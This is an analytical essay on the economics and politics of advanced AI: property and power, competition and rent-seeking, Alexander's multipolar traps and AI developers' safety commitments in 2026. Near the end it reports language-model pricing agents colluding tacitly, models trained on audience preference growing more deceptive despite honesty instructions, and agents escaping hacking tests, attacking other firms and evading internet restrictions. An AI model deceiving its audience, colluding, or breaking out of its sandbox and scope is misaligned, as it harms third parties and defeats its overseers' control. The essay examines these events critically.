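Trammell and Patel think that, with some imagination, societies could keep enough power in enough hands for people to have a say in the laws. They accept that a ruler with a robot army could suppress a revolt without any popular support, but argue that power can also come from the ability to destroy. AI may give many people that ability, for instance by making it easier to engineer a virus. This is a frightening basis for democracy, because a weapon that makes one citizen's threat credible could also kill all the others.

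There are better reasons to think property rights would last. Retired people own a great deal and produce little, yet younger workers don't rob them. Anyone who holds property, including the owners of AI companies, has reason to worry about a precedent for seizing it. Korinek and Stiglitz add that, historically, the people who set and enforced property rights haven't always been the most intelligent, and that people could threaten to switch off the computers that run AI systems. But they doubt this would work if the gap in intelligence became very large, just as a two-year-old can't enforce property rights against adults.

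The comparison with pensioners has limits too. Pensioners vote, have children among the workers and belong to a group that most workers expect to join. AI agents that owned property wouldn't expect to become human. They might respect one another's property rights but not ours, just as colonial settlers often ignored the land rights of the people they displaced. If machines remain property, the danger comes from people who control enough machines to do without everyone else's consent.

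*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts of this kind and points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while governments still needed human officials, engineers and soldiers, people would keep much of their leverage. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic and egalitarian institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

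Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that a major reason for treating people well would weaken. They don't establish how quickly institutions would change, and laws and habits can outlast the conditions that produced them. But a general strike has little effect once machines can do the strikers' jobs, so people who own nothing can demand a share of the surplus from a much stronger position while employers and governments still need their work.

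## How competition among firms removes profits

Landowners can keep their rent because nobody can make more land. But when a brickworks or an AI model is profitable, competitors can build another brickworks or train another model. So even if machines push wages down to subsistence, the machines' owners may have to pass their gains on to customers or spend them on competing with each other.

Economists count a normal return to investors as one of a firm's costs, so profit in this sense is the revenue left after all costs, including that return. Competition can bring profit to zero while investors still earn, say, 5% a year, so owners can be very rich even in an economy without profits.

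### Why entry stops at nine firms

Suppose identical firms make bricks for a town. If they sell a total of Q loads a year, the price of a load is 100 − Q dollars above the cost of making it, so each additional load lowers the price by a dollar. Each firm must also pay $100 a year for a kiln, however many loads it makes.

A firm that makes one more load gains the margin on that load but loses a dollar on every load it already sells. It therefore expands until the margin in dollars equals the number of loads it sells. With n firms, each sells 100/(n + 1) loads at a margin of 100/(n + 1) dollars, so it earns (100/(n + 1))² dollars before paying for its kiln.

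A lone firm sells 50 loads, earns $2,500 and keeps $2,400 after paying $100 for its kiln. That profit attracts rivals until there are nine firms, each earning $100, just enough to cover its kiln. A tenth firm would cut each firm's earnings to $83, so nobody else enters. The town then grows richer, and the largest possible margin doubles from $100 to $200.

| Largest possible margin | Firms | Price above unit cost | Net profit per firm | Buyers' surplus |
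|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | $50 | $2,400 | $1,250 |
| $100 | 9 | $10 | 0 | $4,050 |
| $200, before anyone enters | 9 | $20 | $300 | $16,200 |
| $200, after entry | 19 | $10 | 0 | $18,050 |

Buyers' surplus is the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they do pay. By this measure, the brickmakers' customers are more than four times as well off as before, while the brickmakers have gained nothing from the town's growth. Competition among the brickmakers passes the gain to their customers, whereas in the farming valley extra families used up the gain from the irrigation channel.

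The newcomers leave the town as a whole $850 worse off. Between the last two rows of the table, buyers gain $1,850 while the nine original firms lose $2,700. Each new firm has to buy a kiln, yet most of what it earns comes from customers it takes from the other firms. The economists Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in 1986 that, for this reason, free entry often brings in too many firms.

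The cost of entry determines how many firms there are and how high prices stay. If a kiln cost $2,500 in the richer town, only three firms would enter, and they would make no net profit even though they charged $50 above unit cost. If a kiln cost $2,000, three firms would still enter and each would keep $500, because a fourth would lower everyone's earnings to $1,600, less than the price of a kiln. An industry with room for only a few firms can therefore stay profitable for a long time, even though anyone is free to join.

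Free entry can also fail to reduce profits at all. If two firms sell identical bricks and undercut each other, the price falls to unit cost and neither can pay for its kiln. A rival who foresees this price war stays out, so the first firm keeps its monopoly.

### Contests that use up the prize

Rivals may also compete for a prize that only one of them can win, such as a patent or an import licence. Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1967 that economists who measured the harm from tariffs and monopolies had left out what people spend to get them. In *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), he modelled such a contest as a lottery in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

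Let the prize be worth V. If one rival spends x and the others spend S in total, he can expect to gain

V·x/(x + S) − x

He stops when another dollar of spending would raise his expected winnings by exactly a dollar. With n equal rivals, that happens when each spends (n − 1)V/n², which makes the total (n − 1)V/n. For a drug patent worth $100 million, the model gives these figures:

| Laboratories in the race | Each spends | Total spending | Expected net gain of all laboratories |
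|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| 5 | $16 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| 10 | $9 million | $90 million | $10 million |

If joining the race also requires a laboratory that costs $1 million, ten rivals will join and spend the last $10 million on laboratories. A patent worth four times as much, $400 million, would attract twenty rivals, who would spend $380 million on the race and $20 million on laboratories, so as a group they would still gain nothing.

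Whether anyone else gains depends on what the money buys. Ten research teams may find a drug sooner than two would, or find several different drugs. When ten firms lobby for one import licence, their lobbying produces very little that anyone wants. Anne Krueger described a costlier version in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), where officials gave out import licences in proportion to a factory's capacity, so firms had a reason to build capacity they didn't need. She estimated that the privileges Indian officials controlled were worth 7.3% of national income in 1964, and that Turkey's import licences were worth about 15% of national product in 1968.

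Those are estimates of what the privileges were worth, and Krueger inferred the waste by assuming that people competed freely for them. Richard Posner made a similar assumption in 1975 when he counted a monopoly's entire expected profit as a cost to society. US airlines fit that assumption fairly well. While regulators kept fares high, airlines competed by adding flights, many of them half empty, until their costs rose towards the fares. Passengers got more departures, though many would have preferred a cheaper ticket.

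Lobbying fits less well, because firms seem to spend far less on it than the favours they receive are worth. This puzzled Tullock. One possible reason is that the rivals are seldom equal. If everyone knows that the minister's cousin will get a licence, few others will spend much trying to win it. The 90% in the table applies to an open contest among ten equal rivals, and many real contests waste less.

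### Survival without calculation

The brickmakers in the example know how their output affects the price, which few real firms do. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that this lack of knowledge hardly affects what economists can predict. When the future is uncertain, every decision has a range of possible results, so an owner can't choose simply by aiming to maximise profit. One choice may have a higher average profit but a greater risk of ruin. But whatever owners base their decisions on, firms that make losses disappear, leaving those that make profits.

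He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving a few days later, even though no traveller planned anything. Similarly, if twelve people in the original town open brickworks on a hunch, each earns $59 but pays $100 for a kiln. Some will give up, leaving about nine brickworks, even though no owner worked out that number.

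To survive, a firm only has to make a profit against its actual rivals, which is much less demanding than making the largest possible profit. As Alchian put it, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". If all nine brickmakers close on Friday afternoons, they can keep doing so until someone starts a brickworks that stays open. Competition removes this kind of slack only when a firm tries to operate without it and can keep the advantage it gains.

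Luck also affects which firms succeed. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost his lead. About a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs are still playing after a thousand years. A firm that has made money for a century may therefore owe its success to chance, and nobody can tell whether it does without knowing how many similar firms started out and what risks they took.

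### Profits that last

If free entry removed high profits quickly, a firm that earned them in one decade would earn ordinary profits in the next. Dennis Mueller tested this in *Profits in the Long Run* (1986) using data on large American manufacturers from 1950 to 1972. Profits moved towards the average, but many of the firms that were most profitable at the start were still above average at the end. His sample included only firms that lasted the whole period. Leaving out the once-profitable firms that failed makes high profits look more lasting than they were.

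*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimated that American listed firms' average markup over marginal cost rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016, and their average profit rate from 1% to 8%. Firms that already had high markups account for most of the increase, while the median markup barely changed. James Traina objected that much of the rise disappears if marketing and management count as running costs. A software company may charge a hundred times what it costs to deliver another copy, but it still has to pay its sales staff and programmers. High markups can therefore reflect high fixed costs, as with the three brickmakers who charged $50 above unit cost and made no profit.

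William Nordhaus estimated that innovating firms keep only 2.2% of the gains from their innovations and that consumers and other producers get the rest. A 2004 Econlib post argued that this is less surprising than it sounds, because corporate profits were only 10% to 15% of national income and much of that was the ordinary return on buildings and equipment, which left little to credit to innovation. The writer also couldn't follow how Nordhaus reached his figure and doubted that it should be treated as definitive.

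Nordhaus's finding is compatible with lasting profits at some firms. A company can charge twice its costs for a product that is worth twenty times the price to its users. If AI added $10 trillion of value, a 2.2% share would still be $220 billion. But if anything like his figure holds for AI, the people who buy its products stand to gain far more than the companies' owners, provided the buyers still have incomes.

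### What AI developers keep

AI developers spend heavily before they sell anything, serve each additional customer cheaply, and face rivals who catch up within months. The price of running a model that reaches a given score on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, fell by a factor of five to ten each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). After limiting the data to open models, which anyone can download and run, and adjusting for cheaper hardware, the paper attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms.

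The trend seems to have continued since. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, Morningstar's investment researchers found that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in the autumn of 2026, a drop by a factor of roughly seven each year.

Falling costs explain much of the drop in prices, but sellers would not have passed the savings on without competition. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by only about four months on average. OpenAI cut the price of one of its leading models by a factor of five in July 2026, and its rival Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus model by 20% in September.

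Some customers switch as soon as a better offer appears. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, developers spent more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's for 133 weeks. That changed in the week of 7 September, after OpenAI released new and cheaper models (Chen Le, 2026, *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事*, Tencent News). A developer can switch by editing a few lines of settings. Large firms are slower because they have to repeat their security checks, but they also benefit from the price war. Chen writes that the price businesses actually pay fell from $1.15 per million tokens (pieces of words) in March to 68 cents.

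Even so, Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it was almost $17 billion. Usage has grown faster than prices have fallen, and many buyers prefer the newest model to a cheap version of last year's. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the most advanced models was rising by a factor of three to eighteen a year, because the models were larger and did more computation for each answer.

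Competition has made the abilities of earlier models almost free, but customers will still pay a lot for the best model available. TechCentral.ie reports that on Vercel, a platform that routes requests between models, open models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money.

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing make it possible to see where that money goes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated what remained of its revenue after various costs. With the operating loss from the same filing, the first half of 2026 looks like this:

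| Use of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue | Cents |
|---|---|
| Running Claude for paying customers | 15 |
| Partner fees and marketing | 19 |
| Everything else, mainly research and training | 70 |
| Operating result | −4 |

A year earlier, serving customers alone had used up 88 cents of each dollar of revenue. The company now charges far more than it costs to answer a request and still doesn't make an operating profit. The three brickmakers with the $2,500 kilns are in the same situation, except that an AI developer has to replace its models much more often than they replace their kilns. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of the company's third-quarter revenue. If half of the research budget counted as a cost of serving customers, 55.5% of revenue would remain after that cost instead of 85%. OnlyCFO admits that half is an arbitrary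 choice, but some correction like this is reasonable for a product that goes out of date in half a year.

In the second quarter, Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million. In the third, it lost $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The research firm Sacra reports that computing took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 48. Anthropic blamed this mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Like the landlord in the valley, the owners of scarce chips and data centres can collect part of the surplus while the firms that rent them compete.

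OpenAI is much further from a profit than Anthropic. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that its adjusted operating margin was −109% in the third quarter, up from −150% in the second, after the company cut prices to win customers. Anthropic's adjusted margin was 15%, excluding costs such as paying staff in shares. The two companies' revenues aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026).

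These losses don't prove that competition has already removed the profits. A firm that expects to triple in size buys computers now for next year's customers, so it would lose money for a while even as a monopolist. Investors evidently expect large profits later. They valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, and the price rose by more than 34% on the first day of trading, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. A 4% yearly return on the original valuation would eventually require $60 billion a year in profit, which is not far below the company's entire annual revenue at its third-quarter pace.

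The size of the necessary investment may help Anthropic by keeping competitors out. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, which few newcomers could match. But these commitments also put the company at risk. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that its yearly revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending. If several developers build for the same customers and their models become hard to tell apart, a price war could keep them from recovering what they have already invested. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that differences between advanced models may narrow, and that its safety measures could slow it down compared with less cautious rivals.

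So far, buyers have clearly gained from this competition, while developers' profits are still mostly forecast. The strongest evidence on whether developers can keep a profit will come when growth slows. If Anthropic can then spend less on new models without losing customers, it will have a surplus to keep.

### Whether pricing software would keep prices high

Sellers can protect their profits by agreeing not to compete, and software could make that easier. Such an agreement is hard to sustain because each seller gains by breaking it. Suppose five firms share a monopoly profit of $2,500 a month, or $500 each. One of them could undercut the rest slightly and take nearly the whole $2,500 for a month, after which the others would retaliate and profits would vanish. A firm that kept to the high price would need five months to earn as much, or two months if only two firms shared the profit. High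 prices should therefore last longest when there are few sellers and they care about future profits.

Sellers who understand this may keep prices high without speaking to each other. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is hard to prosecute under competition law, which mostly prohibits agreements. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which simple learning programs also arrived at high prices without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward.

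Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to set prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the set-up. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 to make, and a separate model sets each firm's price for 300 rounds. Before each round, the model receives the prices and sales from the previous 100 rounds and the plans it wrote in the last round, because it keeps no memory of its own between rounds. Under the assumed demand, two competing firms would charge about $1.47. A single owner of both would charge $1.92 and earn about 50% more than the two competing firms combined.

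The models soon settled on prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the instructions made a large difference to prices. Models warned not to undermine profitability charged more than models told that a lower price can bring in more sales. The researchers found from the models' written reasoning that concerns about starting a price war helped to keep prices up.

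Later experiments suggest that this result is easy to upset. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), models that had been instructed to value future profits raised prices, and models that cared only about the present competed. The number of sellers mattered as much as the simple arithmetic implies:

| Patient language-model agents | Price increase |
|---|---|
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

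Mixing language models with Q-learning programs prevented lasting collusion within 1,000 rounds, because the simpler Q-learning programs couldn't identify the language models' cooperative moves.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that the outcome also depends on how a firm sets up its agent, with some setups leading to near-monopoly prices and others to ordinary competition. Agents that could see their rivals' prices and received a summary of past prices were among those that competed. This is surprising, since a seller who can see a rival's price can punish a cut at once, which should discourage cuts. Against simple programs that always undercut, language models learned to set a high price for the others to follow, so a clever agent may raise prices even when its rivals can't detect its strategy.

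All of these are simulations with a fixed number of sellers and no new products, and real customers might refuse to pay or look elsewhere. But Stephanie Assad and colleagues found some evidence from a real market when they studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. In places with two competing stations, margins rose by more than a quarter when both adopted it and didn't rise when only one did. Tacit collusion explains this better than the software simply helping a station set better prices. The researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used the software, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

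Sellers who collude may still lose the gains, because high prices attract new firms. If the brickmakers in the original town always charged the monopoly price and shared the sales, they would earn $2,500 a year in total, before paying for their kilns. New firms would keep joining until there were 25, each with just enough income to pay for its kiln. Buyers' surplus would be $1,250 instead of $4,050, and no firm would be any richer. The laboratory results make it doubtful that 25 agents could keep to such a price, and as soon as they failed, the price would fall and buyers would regain the lost surplus. Pricing software is therefore most likely to protect profits where a licence requirement, or the cost of training a leading model, already limits the market to two or three sellers.

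## Races in which competitors give up what they value

Once free entry has removed the brickmakers' profits, none of them can afford an expense that its rivals don't have. Suppose a filter that keeps soot off the town costs $20 a year. With nine firms, each brickworks earns $100 a year and spends all of it on its kiln, so a firm that buys a filter on its own loses $20 a year and eventually closes, even if all nine owners want clean air. If the town makes every brickworks buy a filter, the ninth firm leaves, the price of a load rises by about a dollar, and the remaining eight can pay for both kiln and filter.

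Alexander's 2014 essay describes the pattern behind such multipolar traps. Rivals compete for something, such as profit or votes, and one of them finds that he can get more of it by giving up something else that they all value. The others have to copy him or fall behind. Once all have done so, their relative positions are about the same as before, but everyone has lost what they gave up. The process starts again whenever one of them finds another value to sacrifice.

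He gives fourteen examples. In one, rats settle an empty island and have time for art until the island is full. The artists then die out, as the feasting families did in the valley. In another, parents compete for houses near good schools. A second job helps one couple outbid its neighbours, but when every couple has two incomes, the same families live in the same houses and see less of their children. The laboratories whose spending used up the value of a drug patent were in a similar race, but they gave up money.

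In four of the examples, competition is too weak to ruin anyone but still keeps a bad arrangement going. Scientists would all gain from stricter statistics, for instance, but the first to adopt them would have fewer exciting results to publish.

### A lake with a thousand fish farms

Alexander took one example from his earlier criticism of libertarianism and called it the core of his objection. A thousand owners each run a fish farm on the same lake. In clean water, a farm earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste reduces every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter stops one farm's waste and costs $300 a month.

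If m of the other farms pollute, an owner with a filter earns 700 − m dollars, and an owner without one earns 999 − m.

| Other farms that pollute | Income with a filter | Income without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | $999 |
| 500 | $200 | $499 |
| 999 | −$299 | $0 |

An owner makes $299 more by not having a filter, whatever the others do. But if no one has a filter, the owners all earn nothing, when they could have earned $700 each by all installing one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each gain by betraying the other, but who get longer sentences if both betray than if both keep quiet.

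In Alexander's story, the owners sign a pact to use filters. One of them, Mike, disconnects his and earns $999 while the others earn $699. They see how much he earns and disconnect theirs too.

The pact was worthwhile even without every owner. If k farms have filters, each of them earns k − 300 dollars, so any group of more than 300 farms does better than it would if nobody had a filter. But every farm outside the group earns k dollars, $300 more than each member earns from the same water.

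### What has held these races back

Most people still have something they could sacrifice to get ahead. Alexander gives four reasons why, and thinks technology will weaken all of them.

The first is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it have more food than they can eat, until the fastest breeders among them multiply and finish it. He thinks humanity is living through a similar period of plenty, which Hanson calls the dreamtime. Agents that can copy themselves would use up the surplus much sooner than humans could by having children.

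Physical limits also restrain competition. A slave-owner who gave his slaves no food or sleep would get less work out of them, so even a ruthless owner has a reason to provide some of both. Alexander points out that technology can weaken these limits, since drugs can reduce the need for sleep, tracking devices make escape harder, and robots need neither food nor rest.

Third, people often win a competition by giving others what they want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to please coffee drinkers in America and attract local pickers, so it can't let quality or wages fall too far. This protection fails if the plantation finds a pesticide that makes the drinkers ill without their knowledge, or if a baby boom brings five applicants for every job. A coffee-picking robot would end the need to attract pickers. The protection also doesn't cover a rare bird that lives on the land, unless buyers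 or workers care about it. Alexander sees the same weakness in democracy, because politicians need votes, and better propaganda makes it easier to win votes without serving the voters.

The last restraint is coordination, by which he means an agreement and a way to enforce it. Governments do this with laws and police, and students do it by shunning classmates who cheat. It is the only one of the four he considers a good reason for hope. New technology helps people find each other and organise, but it has also produced payment systems that no government can easily trace or stop. Coordination also works only if the people who want it have most of the power, and an AI stronger than everyone else combined could ignore any agreement.

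A well-run community can't escape these races by itself, because it still has to compete with everyone outside. It can lose, join the race, or spend more and more on its defences. Alexander concludes that only a single power with human values, above all the competitors, could end these races for good.

Enforcement can also keep a terrible arrangement in place. Alexander imagines a country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must unite to kill anyone who refuses or complains. Everyone hates the rule but obeys it because they expect the others to enforce it.

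### Whether the owners could sign a contract

The blogger José Luis Ricón answers Alexander point by point in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*. He thinks the electric-shock country would collapse because people have families. Someone would admit over dinner that the system is nonsense, his relatives wouldn't kill him, and the idea would spread from one trusted friend to another. This works only if nobody informs on the others. A reader disputed Ricón's view that fear alone can't keep such a system stable, and the objection has some support from police states that recruit informers within families.

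His solution for the lake is stronger. The owners write a contract that obliges everyone to run a filter and takes effect only if all thousand of them sign. An owner who refuses therefore can't enjoy clean water at his neighbours' expense. He has to choose between nothing and $700 a month, so he signs. The owners register the contract with a court, which fines anyone who later disconnects a filter. Selfish owners will accept this, and nobody has to run the whole lake.

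The rule that everyone must sign creates a different problem, which Ricón discusses. One owner could refuse to sign unless each of the others pays him. They could pay him up to $700 each without being worse off than before, which would leave him with the lake's entire monthly gain of $700,000. Ricón notes that such payments change who gets the money but not the total. That is true if the owners reach a deal, but all thousand of them can hold out in the same way, and then they may not reach one.

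The owners could instead let the contract take effect at 900 signatures. No single owner could then block it, but up to 100 could stay out and earn $900 a month while the signers earned $600. Ricón thinks courts would have to decide whether anyone had a right to pollute the lake. If they decide that nobody did, they can make the remaining owners comply, and the solution begins to look like the government regulation that Alexander wanted. Similarly, a reader counts it as coercion that local fishers at Port Lameron Harbour claim exclusive rights to the fishery and actively defend them against outsiders.

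Ricón's 95% selfish people wouldn't buy filters without such a contract. Suppose an owner values a dollar of a neighbour's income at five cents. A filter costs him $299 after subtracting the benefit of his own cleaner water, and it gives 999 neighbours a dollar each, which he values at about $50. He would have to value their dollars at 30 cents to install it voluntarily. A little goodwill would do more if it led the owners to meet and draft the contract, which is closer to what Ricón has in mind.

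The contract also depends on a court stronger than any of the signers. Fish farmers in a functioning country have such a court, but rival states don't. Ricón responds that most people don't want war, and he mentions that Canada and Mexico live safely beside a far stronger army. He also points to shrinking nuclear stockpiles and falling American military spending as a share of output. He was writing in 2015, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine led much of Europe to rearm.

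### How often the races run to the end

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that people who despair over Alexander's essay are treating nearly everything as perfect competition. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, he lists what perfect competition requires: many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, full information, a single price, and goods and equipment that can move anywhere at no cost. Few real markets come close to meeting these conditions. A café that pays its staff a little more than a nearby café does usually survives, because some customers prefer its coffee or live closer to it.

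He reviews the fourteen examples and finds that the predicted disaster has mostly not happened. Poisons don't keep turning up in coffee, few employers pay only the minimum wage, and most people in Malthusian conditions have still had lives outside work. The United States long complained that its allies spent too little on defence, the opposite of what one would expect if every country had to arm as fast as it could. He calls Alexander's list of restraints incomplete because so much that people value has survived.

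Ricón adds evidence on the supposed "race to the bottom" between governments that lower taxes and standards to attract business. He writes that if this race were as strong as the simple model implies, the world would be one giant Hong Kong. He cites research that found no such race in pollution or environmental certification, though he accepts some evidence that countries compete by loosening labour laws. He also cites research in which prisoners often cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Most dealings happen more than once, and people who expect to meet again have a reason to keep their word.

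Rivals can also stop competing. Ricón quotes an account of how PayPal and its competitor X.com were wearing themselves out, with many of PayPal's staff working 100-hour weeks, until they merged in 2000. The merger gave the staff some relief, but when sellers agree not to compete, customers outside the agreement can end up paying more, as they did under the brickmakers' monopoly.

Mowshowitz suggests instead that people give up slack so that others will see them do it, and that this hardly ever makes them more efficient. An employee may stay at her desk until nine because her manager notices who leaves early, even if nobody gets more work done. Mowshowitz admits that he hasn't yet justified this claim. If he is right, some sacrifices that seem to come from market pressure come from bad ways of judging loyalty, and a firm could gain by judging people by their work and no longer expecting those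 sacrifices.

The critics have the stronger argument about the present. Alexander's schema explains why some values are under pressure but not how strong the pressure is, and the examples suggest that habit, affection or a modest profit is often enough to withstand it. If three brickworks each keep $500 a year after paying for their kilns, any of them could buy the $20 filter and stay in business.

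They say much less against his forecast. Ricón's case for calm excludes emulations and badly designed superintelligence, which he lists as problems nobody yet knows how to solve. Mowshowitz writes that his optimism won't help against AGI or any other very strong optimisation process, because whoever pursues one goal hard enough will take resources from everything else that uses them. For example, a firm that cares only about output doesn't set out to abolish lunch, but it will eventually take the lunch hour as it gets better at finding time for work.

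### When slack helps a group compete

Alexander later described how slack can help a competitor win. In *Studies On Slack*, he imagines a planet of eyeless animals that can evolve an eye only in three steps. Each step requires a series of rare mutations and makes the animal need 1% more food. An animal with all three parts of the eye would be far fitter than any other, but one or two parts are useless.

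Suppose the first part of an eye is useless on its own and makes an animal need 1% more food, which leaves it with 1% fewer descendants in each generation where food is scarce. After 1,000 generations, animals with this part will have become about 23,000 times rarer relative to those without it. If the second part takes that long to appear, almost no animals with the first part will be left to inherit it. Where food is plentiful, needing 1% more hardly reduces the number of descendants, so animals can keep the useless part until the next one appears. Once some of them can see, they will outcompete animals from places where food was always short.

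The same reasoning applies to organisations. A company may compete fiercely with other companies without requiring its research laboratory to make money every month. The laboratory can then keep developing an invention that loses money for ten years before becoming profitable, and the company may beat rivals that closed their laboratories. So competition between groups can favour slack within them, provided it is slow enough for the benefits to arrive.

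This weakens the claim that fierce competition must remove all slack, but only for slack that eventually helps a group win. Supporting a laboratory may help in this way, but supporting the uncle in the farming valley who is too ill to work probably doesn't. Slack also doesn't guarantee a useful result. Millidge's view that agents with slack mostly drift applies to the animals too, since most animals with spare food will never develop anything as valuable as an eye.

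### Language models that compete for an audience

The Language Log post *"Moloch's bargain"?* claims that the evolutionary forces Alexander described apply to AI agents exactly as they do to people. El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) experimentally tests the first step of his schema, in which a competitor gains by sacrificing something.

El and Zou used small, freely available language models to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another language model played the customers, voters and readers, commenting on competing messages and choosing the one it preferred. They then trained the writing models on the winning messages. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. Neither version directly rewarded lying.

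El and Zou then measured how much better the trained models did with the audience, and checked their messages for false claims and other harmful content. Their headline results were these:

| Setting | Competitive gain | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
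| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The models became less truthful despite instructions to stick to the facts. This is the most worrying result, because a company that trained its sales agent this way might believe the instructions were enough to keep the agent honest.

The percentages in the last column are relative changes, so they can make a small problem look large. If two posts in a hundred had contained disinformation before training, a rise of 188.6% would mean about six did afterwards. The experiment also doesn't show that the models had to lie to win. Training may have made the messages livelier and more specific, and a model that adds specific details to a short product description will sometimes invent them. A seller who trained for persuasion and also penalised false claims might keep most of the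 gain.

If lying does cause some of the gain, the rest of Alexander's schema would follow easily in this setting. When a simulated customer must choose between two pitches, two equally trained sellers will split the sales evenly, just as they did before training. Neither seller keeps the 6.3% gain, but both remain more deceptive than they were.

The simulated customers never receive the product, though. A real customer who orders a steel watch and receives a plastic one can return it, leave a bad review and buy elsewhere next time, and a regulator may fine the seller. The experiment leaves out the repeated dealings that Ricón relies on, so it probably exaggerates how much sellers gain from deception in ordinary shops. It may be a better guide to elections and social media, because a voter rarely finds out which claim misled him and a reader loses nothing from a false post. The language model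 playing the audience may also like things in another model's writing that people would ignore or dislike.

### AI developers in 2026

The companies that train leading AI models offer a test of the schema outside the laboratory. They might sacrifice caution, such as a willingness to delay a model until they know how to control it.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A new version of its policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the same reasoning as that of an owner on the lake who won't pay for a filter while his neighbours pollute.

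Yet developers did pause some work that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

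Staff and executives then began to call for a slower pace across the industry. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between companies, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

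After an agent in training got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. A week later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

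These events can support Alexander's argument. A company with an unusually strong reputation for caution gave up its most demanding promise and cited its rivals as the reason. Its leader then asked for coordination, as someone who understood they were in a multipolar trap would. The race also continued, with Anthropic releasing a new Claude Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay appeared and Google announcing its next leading model before the end of the month.

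They can also support his critics. OpenAI lost weeks of training and postponed a product while competing for customers, without first getting any rival to agree. The companies copied each other's caution as well as price cuts, since OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators within days. Even the February change doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic had stopped caring about a pause. Ricón's fish farmers also refuse to be bound unless the others are, even though they value clean water.

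Who bears the harm explains the timing better than either reading. A farm on the lake suffers only $1 of the $1,000 in damage that its waste causes. But a company whose agents attack another firm faces investigations, angry customers and the possibility that its own systems will be attacked next, so it has selfish reasons to stop. The pauses show that developers could still stop despite competition once an incident had hurt them. They don't show whether a developer would accept a long delay to prevent harm mostly to other people, which the promise that Anthropic dropped had covered.

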